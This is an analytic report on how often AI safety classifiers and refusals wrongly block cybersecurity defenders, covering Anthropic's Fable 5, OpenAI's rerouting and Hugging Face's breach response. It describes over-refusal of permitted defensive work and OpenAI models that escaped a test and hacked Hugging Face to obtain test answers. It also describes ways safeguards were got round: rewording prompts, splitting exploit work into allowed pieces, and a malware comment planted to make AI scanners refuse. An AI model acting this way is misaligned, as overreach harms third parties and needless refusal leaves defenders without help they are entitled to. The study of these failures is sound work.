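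Campbell and colleagues write that they rephrased the refused prompts. If they re-sent only those, random changes could only lower the number of refusals. At a disagreement rate of 7.3%, about 9 or 10 of the 130 prompts would change between two runs, and perhaps 5 of those would go from refusal to answer. Chance alone could then explain about half the drop. If the team rewrote all 130, random changes would go in both directions, and the drop would be much harder to attribute to chance. Sending the original wording a second time would have separated the effect of rephrasing from chance, but the team reports no such control.

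The study gives decent evidence that claiming authorisation didn't help with these models, and weaker evidence that it hurt. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different opening lines, and all three refused one and carried out the other. Linder and colleagues argue that developers should base refusal decisions on technical content rather than framing, weighing how much of an attack the answer would complete and how much harm could follow against the benefit to defenders.

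Campbell and colleagues argue that models should take authorisation into account because it is explicit and auditable in real security work. The two proposals are compatible if proof of authorisation comes from outside the conversation, for instance from a provider that has verified the customer.

### From short questions to whole reports

The 30.5% refusal rate for prompts containing any of the eleven attack terms can't be applied to threat intelligence reports, even for these three models and even though nearly every report contains at least one of the terms. The main reason is that the program searched short requests, where a word like "payload" usually describes what the student wants or is dealing with. In a request to summarise a report, the word belongs to the pasted document, and the user is asking only for a shorter version. The study also recorded only whether a term appeared, so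 it can't show whether a text with fifty of them is refused more often than a text with one. The rate is also imprecise, since with 118 prompts its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 39%.

The study lacks an experiment that separates the effect of the words from that of the subject, and reports would make good material for one. The Copper Heron excerpt describes a complete ransomware attack but contains none of the eleven terms. A vendor would probably have called the larger program a "payload" and the group's server a "C2 server". Those substitutions would move the excerpt from the 11.2% group to the 30.5% group without changing its meaning. Researchers could send both versions to a model many times with the same request for a summary. If the model refused the substituted version more often, the words would be responsible, and if it refused both equally often, the subject would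 be the likelier cause.

If models react to words rather than the subject, an analyst could replace the jargon before pasting a report, and a developer could correct the fault by training on harmless texts that contain the jargon. If they react to the subject, rewording won't help, because a reworded report on ransomware is still about ransomware.

The effect of refusals on the students is also unknown. Campbell and colleagues mention in their methods that they correlated each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. They also labelled whether each prompt described an active incident, but give no figures. Campbell writes that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when damage was already under way, and that this effect disappeared when the prompt mentioned attack terms or authorisation.

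### Newer models

All three models in the study date from 2024, and more recent ones seem to refuse clearly defensive questions much less often. Yang and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on questions from Security StackExchange, a public forum. On 25 questions that three experts agreed were benign, the models gave full answers in 199 of 200 cases. However, the experts kept only clear cases, and a student's hurried prompt about a web shell might not have been included.

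Yang and colleagues put less clear requests in a separate group of 50, where the techniques serve both attack and defence or it is unclear whether the asker has permission. The eight models answered these fully in 301 of 400 cases, answered partly in 76 and refused in 9. In the other 14, the provider blocked the request before the model answered. The experts thought that partial help or refusal could be reasonable for such questions, so the partial answers and refusals aren't clear errors. A phrase search like the one in the competition study would have missed most of the 76 partial answers, and current models may limit their help this way more often than they refuse.

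Defenders have also begun to give AI models more of the work. In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, qweary (2026), a member of the attacking side, reports that Anthropic entered a team made up entirely of Claude models in the competition's 2026 final. Campbell and colleagues worry that the standing instructions for such agents, which usually state that the agent has permission to investigate threats, could cause refusals as the students' statements seemed to. They tested only single messages from people, so this is a conjecture.

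The source of refusals may also be shifting from models to the safeguards around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, refused none of the 50 ambiguous requests, but OpenAI's separate safeguards blocked 10 of them.

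## Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and put Fable 5 on general sale with safety classifiers. These screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities or speed up frontier AI development.

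Without the classifiers, Fable 5 almost never refuses a harmless request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports a test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With the classifiers off and no standing instructions, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the requests and Fable 5.1 refused none. The test doesn't isolate security questions, but it suggests that most over-refusals on these models come from the classifiers, so training the models to refuse less would do little to reduce them.

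### A probe and a second model

Fable 5.1 screens for harmful cyber use in two stages. The first is a probe, a small classifier that screens all traffic by reading the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If a conversation looks related to cybersecurity, a separate language model trained for the purpose examines it, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, uses the same kinds of stages, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

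The design saves money because the second model examines only part of the traffic. It also protects ordinary conversations, since a wrong block usually requires both stages to make a mistake. Suppose the probe sends 1% of conversations about cooking to the second model, which wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless conversations it receives. Only 0.1% of the cooking conversations would be blocked. The first stage gives threat intelligence reports almost no protection, because they are about cybersecurity and the probe is supposed to send them on. If it sent on 95% of harmless requests about these reports, 9.5% of all such requests would be blocked. These numbers are invented, but an analyst's false-positive rate should depend mostly on how well the second model distinguishes defence from attack.

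Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, which it altered to resemble the jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) that concerned it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red teamers (programs that try to break the safeguards). It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it believes widespread abuse would happen through such tasks. An agent investigating an intrusion resembles these examples more than a single question from an analyst does, so defenders' agents may run into more false positives than defenders themselves. Anthropic has not published a comparison of the two.

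### What happens to a flagged request

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, when a classifier flags a request in the web, desktop or mobile app, the app sends it to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user which model answered. A flagged API request returns a refusal with a coded reason by default, and the developer must either write a retry or switch on automatic fallback to get an answer.

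For an analyst who pastes the Copper Heron excerpt into the app, a wrong flag therefore means a summary from a weaker model, with a notice saying so. A company that runs hundreds of reports through the API overnight could find gaps in its results. The loss in quality from a fallback is harder to judge. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers fired consistently across its capability tests, but those tests measure skills such as writing exploits. Opus 4.8 may summarise a report as well as Fable 5.1 and still be worse at analysing unfamiliar malware.

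*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that most evaluators of Fable 5 used the API and got outright refusals. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead switched to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log event, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic originally planned to lower the quality of answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. After a day of protest, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback. The cyber classifier had a visible fallback from the start, so analysts can at least notice and report its mistakes.

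### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders. The last column of the table shows how Anthropic's lists apply to requests a defender might make about the Copper Heron excerpt.

| Category | Examples from Anthropic's lists | Intended treatment on Fable 5 | A defender's request |
|---|---|---|---|
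| Benign | Log analysis, threat hunting, incident response, malware reverse engineering, high-level descriptions of cyber activity | Allow | Summarise the attack and list what to search for |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, dark web research, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" | Scan the group's server to see what else it runs |
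| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, persistence, privilege escalation, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors | Repeat the logon-key step on a test machine to check that the alert works |
| Prohibited | Malware development, command-and-control, defence evasion, ransomware | Block | Write a harmless imitation of Tallowbox that tries to get past the company's antivirus software |

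One person could make all four requests while using the same report to protect her company. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including defence evasion, but prohibits them because of their potential for harm and because they appear so often in real attacks. It says that legitimate and harmful requests for high-risk work differ in who is asking and with what authorisation. A classifier can't check either from the text of a conversation, so Fable 5 blocks these requests for all users.

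Some of the boundaries fall within an analyst's ordinary work. Reverse engineering malware is benign, but modifying or debugging it is prohibited, even though an analyst may have to modify a sample before it will run under observation. Decoding a scrambled script is part of reverse engineering, while scrambling one is defence evasion. Fable 5.1 also blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which most malware reaches an analyst. An analyst may ask what such a program does but not what vulnerabilities it has, although both questions start from the same file and require much of the same analysis.

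The lists don't directly address detailed accounts of a single attack. "High-level descriptions" are benign, but a threat intelligence report is much more detailed, down to individual commands. Most reasons for reading one fall under threat hunting or incident response, so a request to summarise one should pass if the classifier classifies requests by purpose rather than subject.

### The safety margin

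The classifiers deliberately block more than the four categories require, to leave a safety margin. Anthropic says a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and expected the extra false positives to frustrate users.

The margin catches more harmful requests and also acts as a buffer against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and a user who gets slightly past the line will probably reach only harmless content. Anthropic also says it put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and left improvements in precision for later.

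The classifier's false-positive rate depends on whether blocks inside the margin count as errors. Suppose 1,000 requests are benign according to Anthropic's lists, and 150 of them fall inside the margin. The classifier blocks 140 of those 150 and 17 of the other 850. Judged against the lists, its false-positive rate is 157 out of 1,000, or 15.7%. Judged against the line Anthropic told it to enforce, the rate is 17 out of 850, or 2%. Users experience the 15.7% rate, most of which comes from Anthropic's decision to include a margin rather than from classifier mistakes. Anthropic could lower that rate by shrinking the margin, at the risk of missing more harmful requests.

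SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes some of the benefit of the strict setting. An automated attacker tried to get the models to carry out offensive tasks, with up to 400 turns and the option to rewind whenever a safeguard blocked it. By Anthropic's count, it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that the tasks were mostly simple, some involving little more than encrypting files on a remote server. The comparison is also between two models, each with its own full set of safeguards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the strict setting. The figures can't rule out that a less strict setting would have kept most of the benefit.

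### The rates at launch

At launch, Anthropic said that fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions. The security news site The Hacker News pointed out that this figure includes correct fallbacks, so it puts an upper limit on total disruption but does not give a false-positive rate. The figure also covers sessions by all users, most of whom presumably never asked about security, so the rate for analysts could be far higher.

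*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test, reports block rates by subject. It put 120 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test is undated but comes from before 30 June, and Anthropic suspended access on 12 June, so it dates from the model's first few days on sale. The intervals in the table are exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

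| Subject | Questions blocked | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |

The classifier blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, but 15 are too few to show that it rarely makes mistakes. Even if it blocked one in five questions of this type, it would block none of 15 about 3.5% of the time. The test would need 72 questions without a block to bring the upper limit of the interval for the block rate below 5%. The interval also assumes a random sample, whereas the test used the first 15 questions in each subject.

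The test counted a block when Claude Code returned an error, so a flagged security question that fell back to Opus 4.8 and got an answer would have counted as a pass. This is unlikely, because biology flags in the same set-up did produce errors, but the test apparently didn't check which model had replied. Short exam questions are also a poor substitute for several pages about a ransomware attack. The test's write-up suggests that the cyber classifier may react to code and operational content but ignore concepts. If so, reports containing commands could be flagged much more often than the exam questions.

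The write-up calls the biology result a "mis-fire" and emphasizes that school biology was blocked more often than virology. That difference could easily be chance, since a gap this large would appear in about one test in ten if both subjects had the same block rate. The 15 blocks were also not accidental, as Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The contrast between 0 of 15 and 15 of 15 therefore reflects, at least in part, how broadly Anthropic chose to set each classifier.

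### Complaints from researchers

The most prominent complaint about the cyber classifier concerns a test by Amazon researchers. They gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities, along with new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher quoted by Willison (2026), says that Fable 5 refused when asked to "review the code for security issues". The researchers then asked it to "fix this code" and manually turned the output, in several steps, into scripts that tested the patches. Willison reports that Moussouris considers it absurd to call this a jailbreak, since coding models are meant to fix bugs and security bugs are the most important ones to fix.

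Both requests had the same purpose and used the same code, so the classifier seems to have reacted to the mention of security. A request to summarise a threat intelligence report can hardly avoid mentioning security, so an analyst couldn't get past the classifier as easily as the Amazon researchers did.

Understanding AI described the filters as "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model". The day after launch, its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. By publication, Fable 5 answered the question normally. Either Anthropic had already adjusted the classifier or the classifier gave inconsistent results. In either case, a false-positive rate measured on one day may not hold a week later.

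Anthropic defends releasing an overcautious Fable 5 by saying that waiting until the biology classifier was precise enough would have delayed the model by weeks or months, including for the many users who never ask about biology. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the safeguards overeager but notes that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. On this view, an analyst whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 is no worse off than before Fable 5 was released.

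This is a good argument for someone who uses the app and wants a summary. It is weaker when the request comes through the API without a fallback, or when a defender needs more than Opus 4.8 can do. For defenders who need more, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives vetted security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. The program lets Anthropic check authorisation, but it doesn't help analysts who haven't applied or whose applications are pending.

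### The stricter classifier of 30 June

The Amazon test also led Anthropic to tighten the classifier. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then investigated and found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had involved routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The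 government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

If Anthropic's assessment of the danger is right, the new classifier inconvenienced programmers to stop something that other models could already do. Risk alone doesn't explain that choice well. The company worked closely with the government on its response, and a visible fix probably made it easier to get the model back on sale. A classifier's false-positive rate can therefore depend on both what the developer thinks is dangerous and what a regulator will accept.

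### Opus 5 and the retuned biology classifier

In July Anthropic released Opus 5, which it had intentionally not trained on cyber tasks, with looser rules. Its classifiers let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code but block penetration testing, exploit generation and vulnerability scans of compiled programs. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic says it expects these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The announcement doesn't give either model's intervention rate, so the drop could be from 4% to 0.6% or from 40% to 6%.

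*Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, reports that safety classifiers triggered 42% of the time on Frontier-Bench with Fable 5 and 5% with Opus 5. That 88% drop is close to Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include these percentages, but a footnote confirms that Opus 4.8 took over on the benchmark when classifiers refused a request to either model. According to the commentary, the classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered on this benchmark.

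Frontier-Bench covers coding and knowledge work, including a task to rebuild a machine part in 3D from a drawing. A 42% flag rate is very high for such a test, even if some of the flagged tasks did involve security or biology. The effect on a user depends on whether the rate is per model call or per task, because flags add up over a long job. If each call had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a job of 50 calls would finish without a flag only about 61% of the time. At 5% per call, that falls to about 8%. These figures are rough because real flags cluster on particular subjects, but a low rate per call can still mean frequent interruptions for an agent working through many reports.

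In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, the set of rules for what the classifier should allow, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Fable 5 still hands over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which now go to Opus 5.

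Unlike a looser threshold, better rules and training can reduce fallbacks without letting more harmful requests through, because the classifier learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It doesn't say how much recall changed, so some of the 85% reduction in fallbacks could have come from missing more harmful requests.

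### Fable 5.1

The system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports that Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyber tasks, but decided to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 already did. Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more often than Opus 5's. The same defensive request can therefore pass on one Anthropic model and fail on another, partly because Anthropic accepts less risk with a more capable model.

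To measure the improvement on defensive work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5. Anthropic shows the rates in a chart but doesn't state them in the text. Data Science Dojo, a training company, says cyber false positives fell by 60%, but that number doesn't appear in the system card's account of the test and needs confirmation.

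The method probably makes the classifiers look better than they would to a threat analyst, because sessions that a language model recognises as purely defensive are the easier cases and may be easy for another classifier too. Anthropic lists secure coding, patching, incident response, containment and defensive configuration among the tasks where blocks became rarer. It doesn't list reading threat intelligence reports, and the classifiers could do well on patching code but poorly on reports without the overall result showing it.

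Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against the automated attacker, despite blocking less defensive work. This suggests that some of the launch version's false positives added little or no safety. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's separate test of harmful requests, and a test that easy is a weak check on whether looser settings let harmful requests through.

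Other tests show how much the classifiers still withhold. The security company Gray Swan used its automated attacker to try 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions on Fable 5.1, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. That is an excellent defensive record, but defenders might also ask the dual-use questions. Since an attacker trained to get around safeguards got nothing useful on 98 of those, a defender who asked plainly would probably have had to rely on the fallback model.

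A wider margin also has limits as a defence. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 never produced a complete working exploit by itself. But in ten sessions, the testers split the job into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as patches, tests for those patches and explanations of a type of flaw. In four of those sessions they obtained an exploit, using a weaker model for the critical steps. To stop this by widening the margin, Anthropic would have to block requests for patches and explanations, which are among the most common things defenders ask for.

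## Hugging Face's blocked investigation of its own breach

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its internal systems, stolen credentials and moved between several groups of servers over a weekend. The company tried to use Claude models to investigate about two weeks after Fable 5 went back on sale, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work.

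When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it didn't know whose model had attacked it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI identified the intruder five days later as its own GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack when they escaped the test environment, apparently to get the test's answers from Hugging Face. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual classifiers, so the attacker operated without the kind of safeguards that later hindered the defenders.

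### The work the models refused

Hugging Face recovered a log of about 17,600 actions by the agent from another organisation's server, which the agent had taken over as a base, and matched the log with its own records. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, with 44% of the actions on 11 July.

Nobody could read the whole log in a reasonable time, so the team gave it to AI agents. The agents had to reconstruct the order of events, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Analysts do much of this work before writing a threat intelligence report.

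The team first used commercial models through their APIs. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit payloads (the code an attacker runs after finding a way in). The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. By running the model itself, Hugging Face also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

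The July disclosure doesn't name the commercial models. Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze, this account identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, and complains that their guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. Telkom University's *AI Safety Regulations in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026) presumes that the team also tried OpenAI's models, but notes that Hugging Face named only Anthropic.

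Hatagale writes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the Claude models refused "a large part of the work", so some requests probably succeeded. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) names payload analysis as the refused task, while Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked tasks more broadly as malware analysis and incident response.

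Payload analysis was important to the investigation because the intruding agent had compressed and scrambled much of the data it moved. An ordinary text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team eventually recovered. GLM-5.2 worked out the scrambling method and found the key, which the agent had left in its own logs. Without that step, Hugging Face would have had a very incomplete list of stolen credentials. It also began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution, which would have limited the harm.

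Anthropic lists incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign, so by its own policy most of these blocks were probably over-refusals, even if some fell within its safety margin. Opus also declined, which weakens the argument that defenders lose little when Fable declines a request because they can still use Opus. However, the published accounts don't give the version of Opus or establish whether the model itself or a separate classifier stopped each request.

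### How the log differs from a threat report

Hugging Face's team had to send raw logs containing the attack itself, whereas a student who asks how a piece of malware works sends a short question in ordinary language. The technical appendix is the part of a threat intelligence report most similar to these logs, but it differs from them in several ways.

| | Hugging Face's log | Appendix of a threat report |
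|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 17,600 actions | Usually a short list, as in the FBI's Gunra advisory |
| Selection | Every action the team could recover, including thousands of failed attempts | The traces an author thinks defenders should search for |
| Commands | Large numbers, some with scrambled payloads | A few, chosen to illustrate a technique |
| Credentials | Some that the intruder had stolen | Normally removed |
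| Signs of a defensive purpose | Almost none unless the investigator adds them | Publisher's name, headings, ATT&CK codes and advice |

An analyst who pastes only the appendix loses some of the last row's context. Even so, while the log was mostly commands, the appendix is mostly addresses and hashes, which help defenders find an intrusion but don't help anyone carry one out.

The request was also more ambiguous than a request to summarise a report. An investigator trying to cancel stolen credentials and a thief trying to use them would both need a list of the credentials in the stolen data, and either could claim to work in incident response. Wrongly helping someone summarise a public report gives away almost nothing new, but sorting stolen data for a thief could directly advance an attack. A safeguard that blocked Hugging Face's log might therefore have good reason to allow a report on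 the same break-in.

The problem was worse for larger requests. As a hypothetical example, suppose each action in the log had an independent 1% chance of triggering a block on the whole request that contained it. A request with 10 actions would be blocked about 10% of the time, and one with 100 actions about 63% of the time. Smaller requests would have gotten more of the log through, but each would have shown the model less of the attack, and the team needed to connect events that were far apart.

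The gaps could also include the most important actions. By Hatagale's account, only 56 of the actions, about 0.3% of the total, involved copying data out, so a model could process 99% of the log and miss all 56. If a safeguard reacts most strongly to the clearest signs of theft, the model would be more likely to miss these actions than others.

Using agents to analyse the log may have further raised the risk of being blocked, because Anthropic gave extra weight to long agent tasks when it trained Fable 5's classifiers. A classifier that sees only part of the exchange could misclassify an agent reading thousands of attack commands as one carrying them out.

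Ordinary threat reports have since covered the same break-in. The interactive version of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* removes or disguises live credentials, server names and indicators but leaves the techniques as the company observed them. Elastic, a security software company, matched the stages of the attack to its detection rules. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, draws on 510 files that a threat intelligence team retrieved from two public repositories where the agent had stored its tools and some stolen data.

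Researchers could use this material to test how much the text around attack commands affects refusals. They could give a model a set of commands from the replay with no explanation, then the same commands with ATT&CK codes and defensive advice, and ask for a summary each time. If the model refused only the bare commands, Hugging Face's experience would be little evidence of how models handle threat reports. If it refused both, the attack content itself would be the more likely cause, and models might also refuse reports that print commands.

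### The missing counts

Hugging Face's account is good evidence that safeguards can block a real investigation, but it can't provide a false-positive rate. The company hasn't published how many requests it sent, how many failed or how any of them were worded. "A large part of the work" could mean hundreds of blocked requests or a few essential ones. The accounts also don't mention whether the team explained its purpose in the requests, tried rewording them or had applied for Anthropic's program for vetted defenders.

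Published cases will tend to be the bad ones, because a company that got all the help it wanted would have had little reason to write about it. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, considers closed models dangerous to rely on during an attack, because they may decline to look at malicious code and the provider may flag the defender's account. He didn't say that Anthropic had flagged Hugging Face's account. The disclosure is more restrained than some reactions to it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models, whereas Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

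GLM-5.2's success doesn't show what caused the blocks either. It has a different developer and different training, and Hugging Face ran it without a provider's classifiers. Any of these differences could explain why it did the work. A better comparison would be to run one model on the same log with its external classifiers on and off. If the model answered only with the classifiers off, they would be responsible for the blocks.

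The effect of the blocks is also hard to estimate. Hatagale attributes some of the lost response time to a separate failure in Hugging Face's monitoring, which recognised the attack but did not rate it as critical and alert the staff on call. None of the accounts gives the time the team spent on blocked requests before it switched models, or claims that the intruder stayed longer because of the blocks.

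Hugging Face said it was passing its experience on to the providers. OpenAI responded publicly by adding the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which gives approved defenders fewer restrictions. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's safeguards had blocked the investigation, since OpenAI also had its own part in the attack to make up for. None of these accounts quotes a reply from Anthropic, whose models Hugging Face did name, so it is unclear whether Anthropic considered the blocks a mistake or an expected result of its safety margin.

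### An alarming comment inside malware

In August 2026, the security company ESET found attackers trying to trigger a refusal. *GuardBreaker* (WeLiveSecurity, 2026), an article on ESET's news site, describes a malicious script for downloading more malware, which the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The group had added a comment, which is text that a computer ignores when it runs the script, containing an alarming request unrelated to the attack.

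ESET believes the group wanted the comment to make an AI scanner refuse to continue, so that it would never examine the malicious code below. ESET hasn't reported that the method worked on any particular scanner. The security company Socket has found malicious software packages from other attackers that contain text meant to trigger safety policies.

The effect of such a refusal depends on how the software using the model handles it. A scanner that records a refusal as "nothing found" would let the script through, while one that sends refused files to another check could still catch it. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, recommends combining AI analysis with other methods, such as running a suspicious file in isolation to observe its behaviour.

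The UAC-0099 script and Hugging Face's log could both lead a safeguard to mistake alarming text in the material under examination for the user's own request. But Hugging Face's log was full of attack material, whereas the script relies on a single passage to determine how a model treats the whole file.

A classifier can have the same weakness, depending on how it combines scores. Suppose a threat report has 20 passages, of which 19 score 0.1 and one, a quotation from the attackers, scores 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, a system that uses the highest score would block the report, while one that averages the scores would get about 0.14 and let it through. But averaging could also let through a long harmless document with one dangerous page. A report on the UAC-0099 script has to describe the comment and may quote it, as Help Net Security did in part. Text that the attackers wrote to stop a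 scanner could therefore also stop a defender from getting a summary of the report.

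## OpenAI's rerouting of cyber requests and access for verified defenders

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, the program it opened to Hugging Face after the break-in, on 5 February 2026, together with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wasn't sure the model had reached that level but added stricter safeguards as a precaution. The program was for defenders who would run into those safeguards. OpenAI admits in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that earlier restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work".

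### How rerouting works

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sorts cyber requests into three groups. OpenAI trained the model to answer low-risk dual-use requests in full. For high-risk dual-use requests, such as those about complex exploits or large-scale scanning, the model should help as much as it can while leaving out risky details. It should refuse to help with harmful actions, such as stealing credentials from someone else's system.

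A separate monitor checks prompts, answers and the model's tool use. A fast classifier picks out cybersecurity content, and a reasoning model then sorts it into one of the three groups. OpenAI can send flagged traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 and count a strike against the account. People who often make high-risk requests have to verify their identity to keep full access.

According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide on a developer's blog, repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sends. Counting flags puts defenders who send many requests at a disadvantage. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless security requests, an analyst who sends 300 a week would collect about three flags a week, while a web developer who sends five would collect about one every 20 weeks.

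### The monitor's errors

OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and requests on the border between low and high risk. On the coding model's answers, the monitor had a recall of 88.8% and a precision of 24.1%, so about three in four flags were wrong. On users' prompts, recall was 77.8% and precision 37.1%. OpenAI says it chose high recall over precision and that the safeguards will sometimes block low-risk use.

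The false-positive rate depends on the mix of cases in the test, which the system card doesn't give. If the test contained N answers that broke the policy and B that didn't, the monitor correctly flagged 0.888N. At a precision of 24.1%, it wrongly flagged

0.888N × (0.759 ÷ 0.241) ≈ 2.8N

The false-positive rate is therefore 2.8N/B. It would be 93% if there were three acceptable answers for every violation, and 28% if there were ten. Both rates would be poor, but they wouldn't apply to ordinary traffic, where most requests are much easier to judge.

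False positives can also make the system less safe. OpenAI notes that they add to the material that needs review and can delay the discovery of real attackers. The monitor also missed some content that it should have blocked. Outside testers found 132 examples in 2,151 hours of searching.

For real traffic, OpenAI's developer documentation page *Cyber Safety* says only that the company expects the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". As with Anthropic's figure for all sessions, a small share of all traffic could still include a large share of security work.

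### Complaints and the February fault

OpenAI intended to notify users when it rerouted their requests, but at first only a test version of its command-line tool displayed the notice. On 12 February, a user posted a log on the forum Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). He had suspected the switch because replies had become slower, and the log showed GPT-5.2 answering in place of the model he had chosen. He later wrote that the problem had returned even though he had verified his identity. In another thread, started by the user usefulposter, a commenter blamed a bug that had wrongly flagged some accounts and seemed to be fixed. Neither discussion gives the number of users affected, and a forum comment is weak evidence for the cause.

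Complaints continued after February. Vaughan cites reports from one user who was reorganising an app's interface and another who was working on a machine-learning contest. If the monitor worked as OpenAI describes, both of its stages must have been wrong in these cases, since the fast classifier should not have flagged work unrelated to security. The reports come only from people annoyed enough to file one, so they don't show how often requests are wrongly rerouted.

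Vaughan advises developers to state their defensive purpose in the prompt, but offers no measurements showing that this helps. In the student competition, prompts that stated authorisation were refused more often.

### Safeguards on newer models

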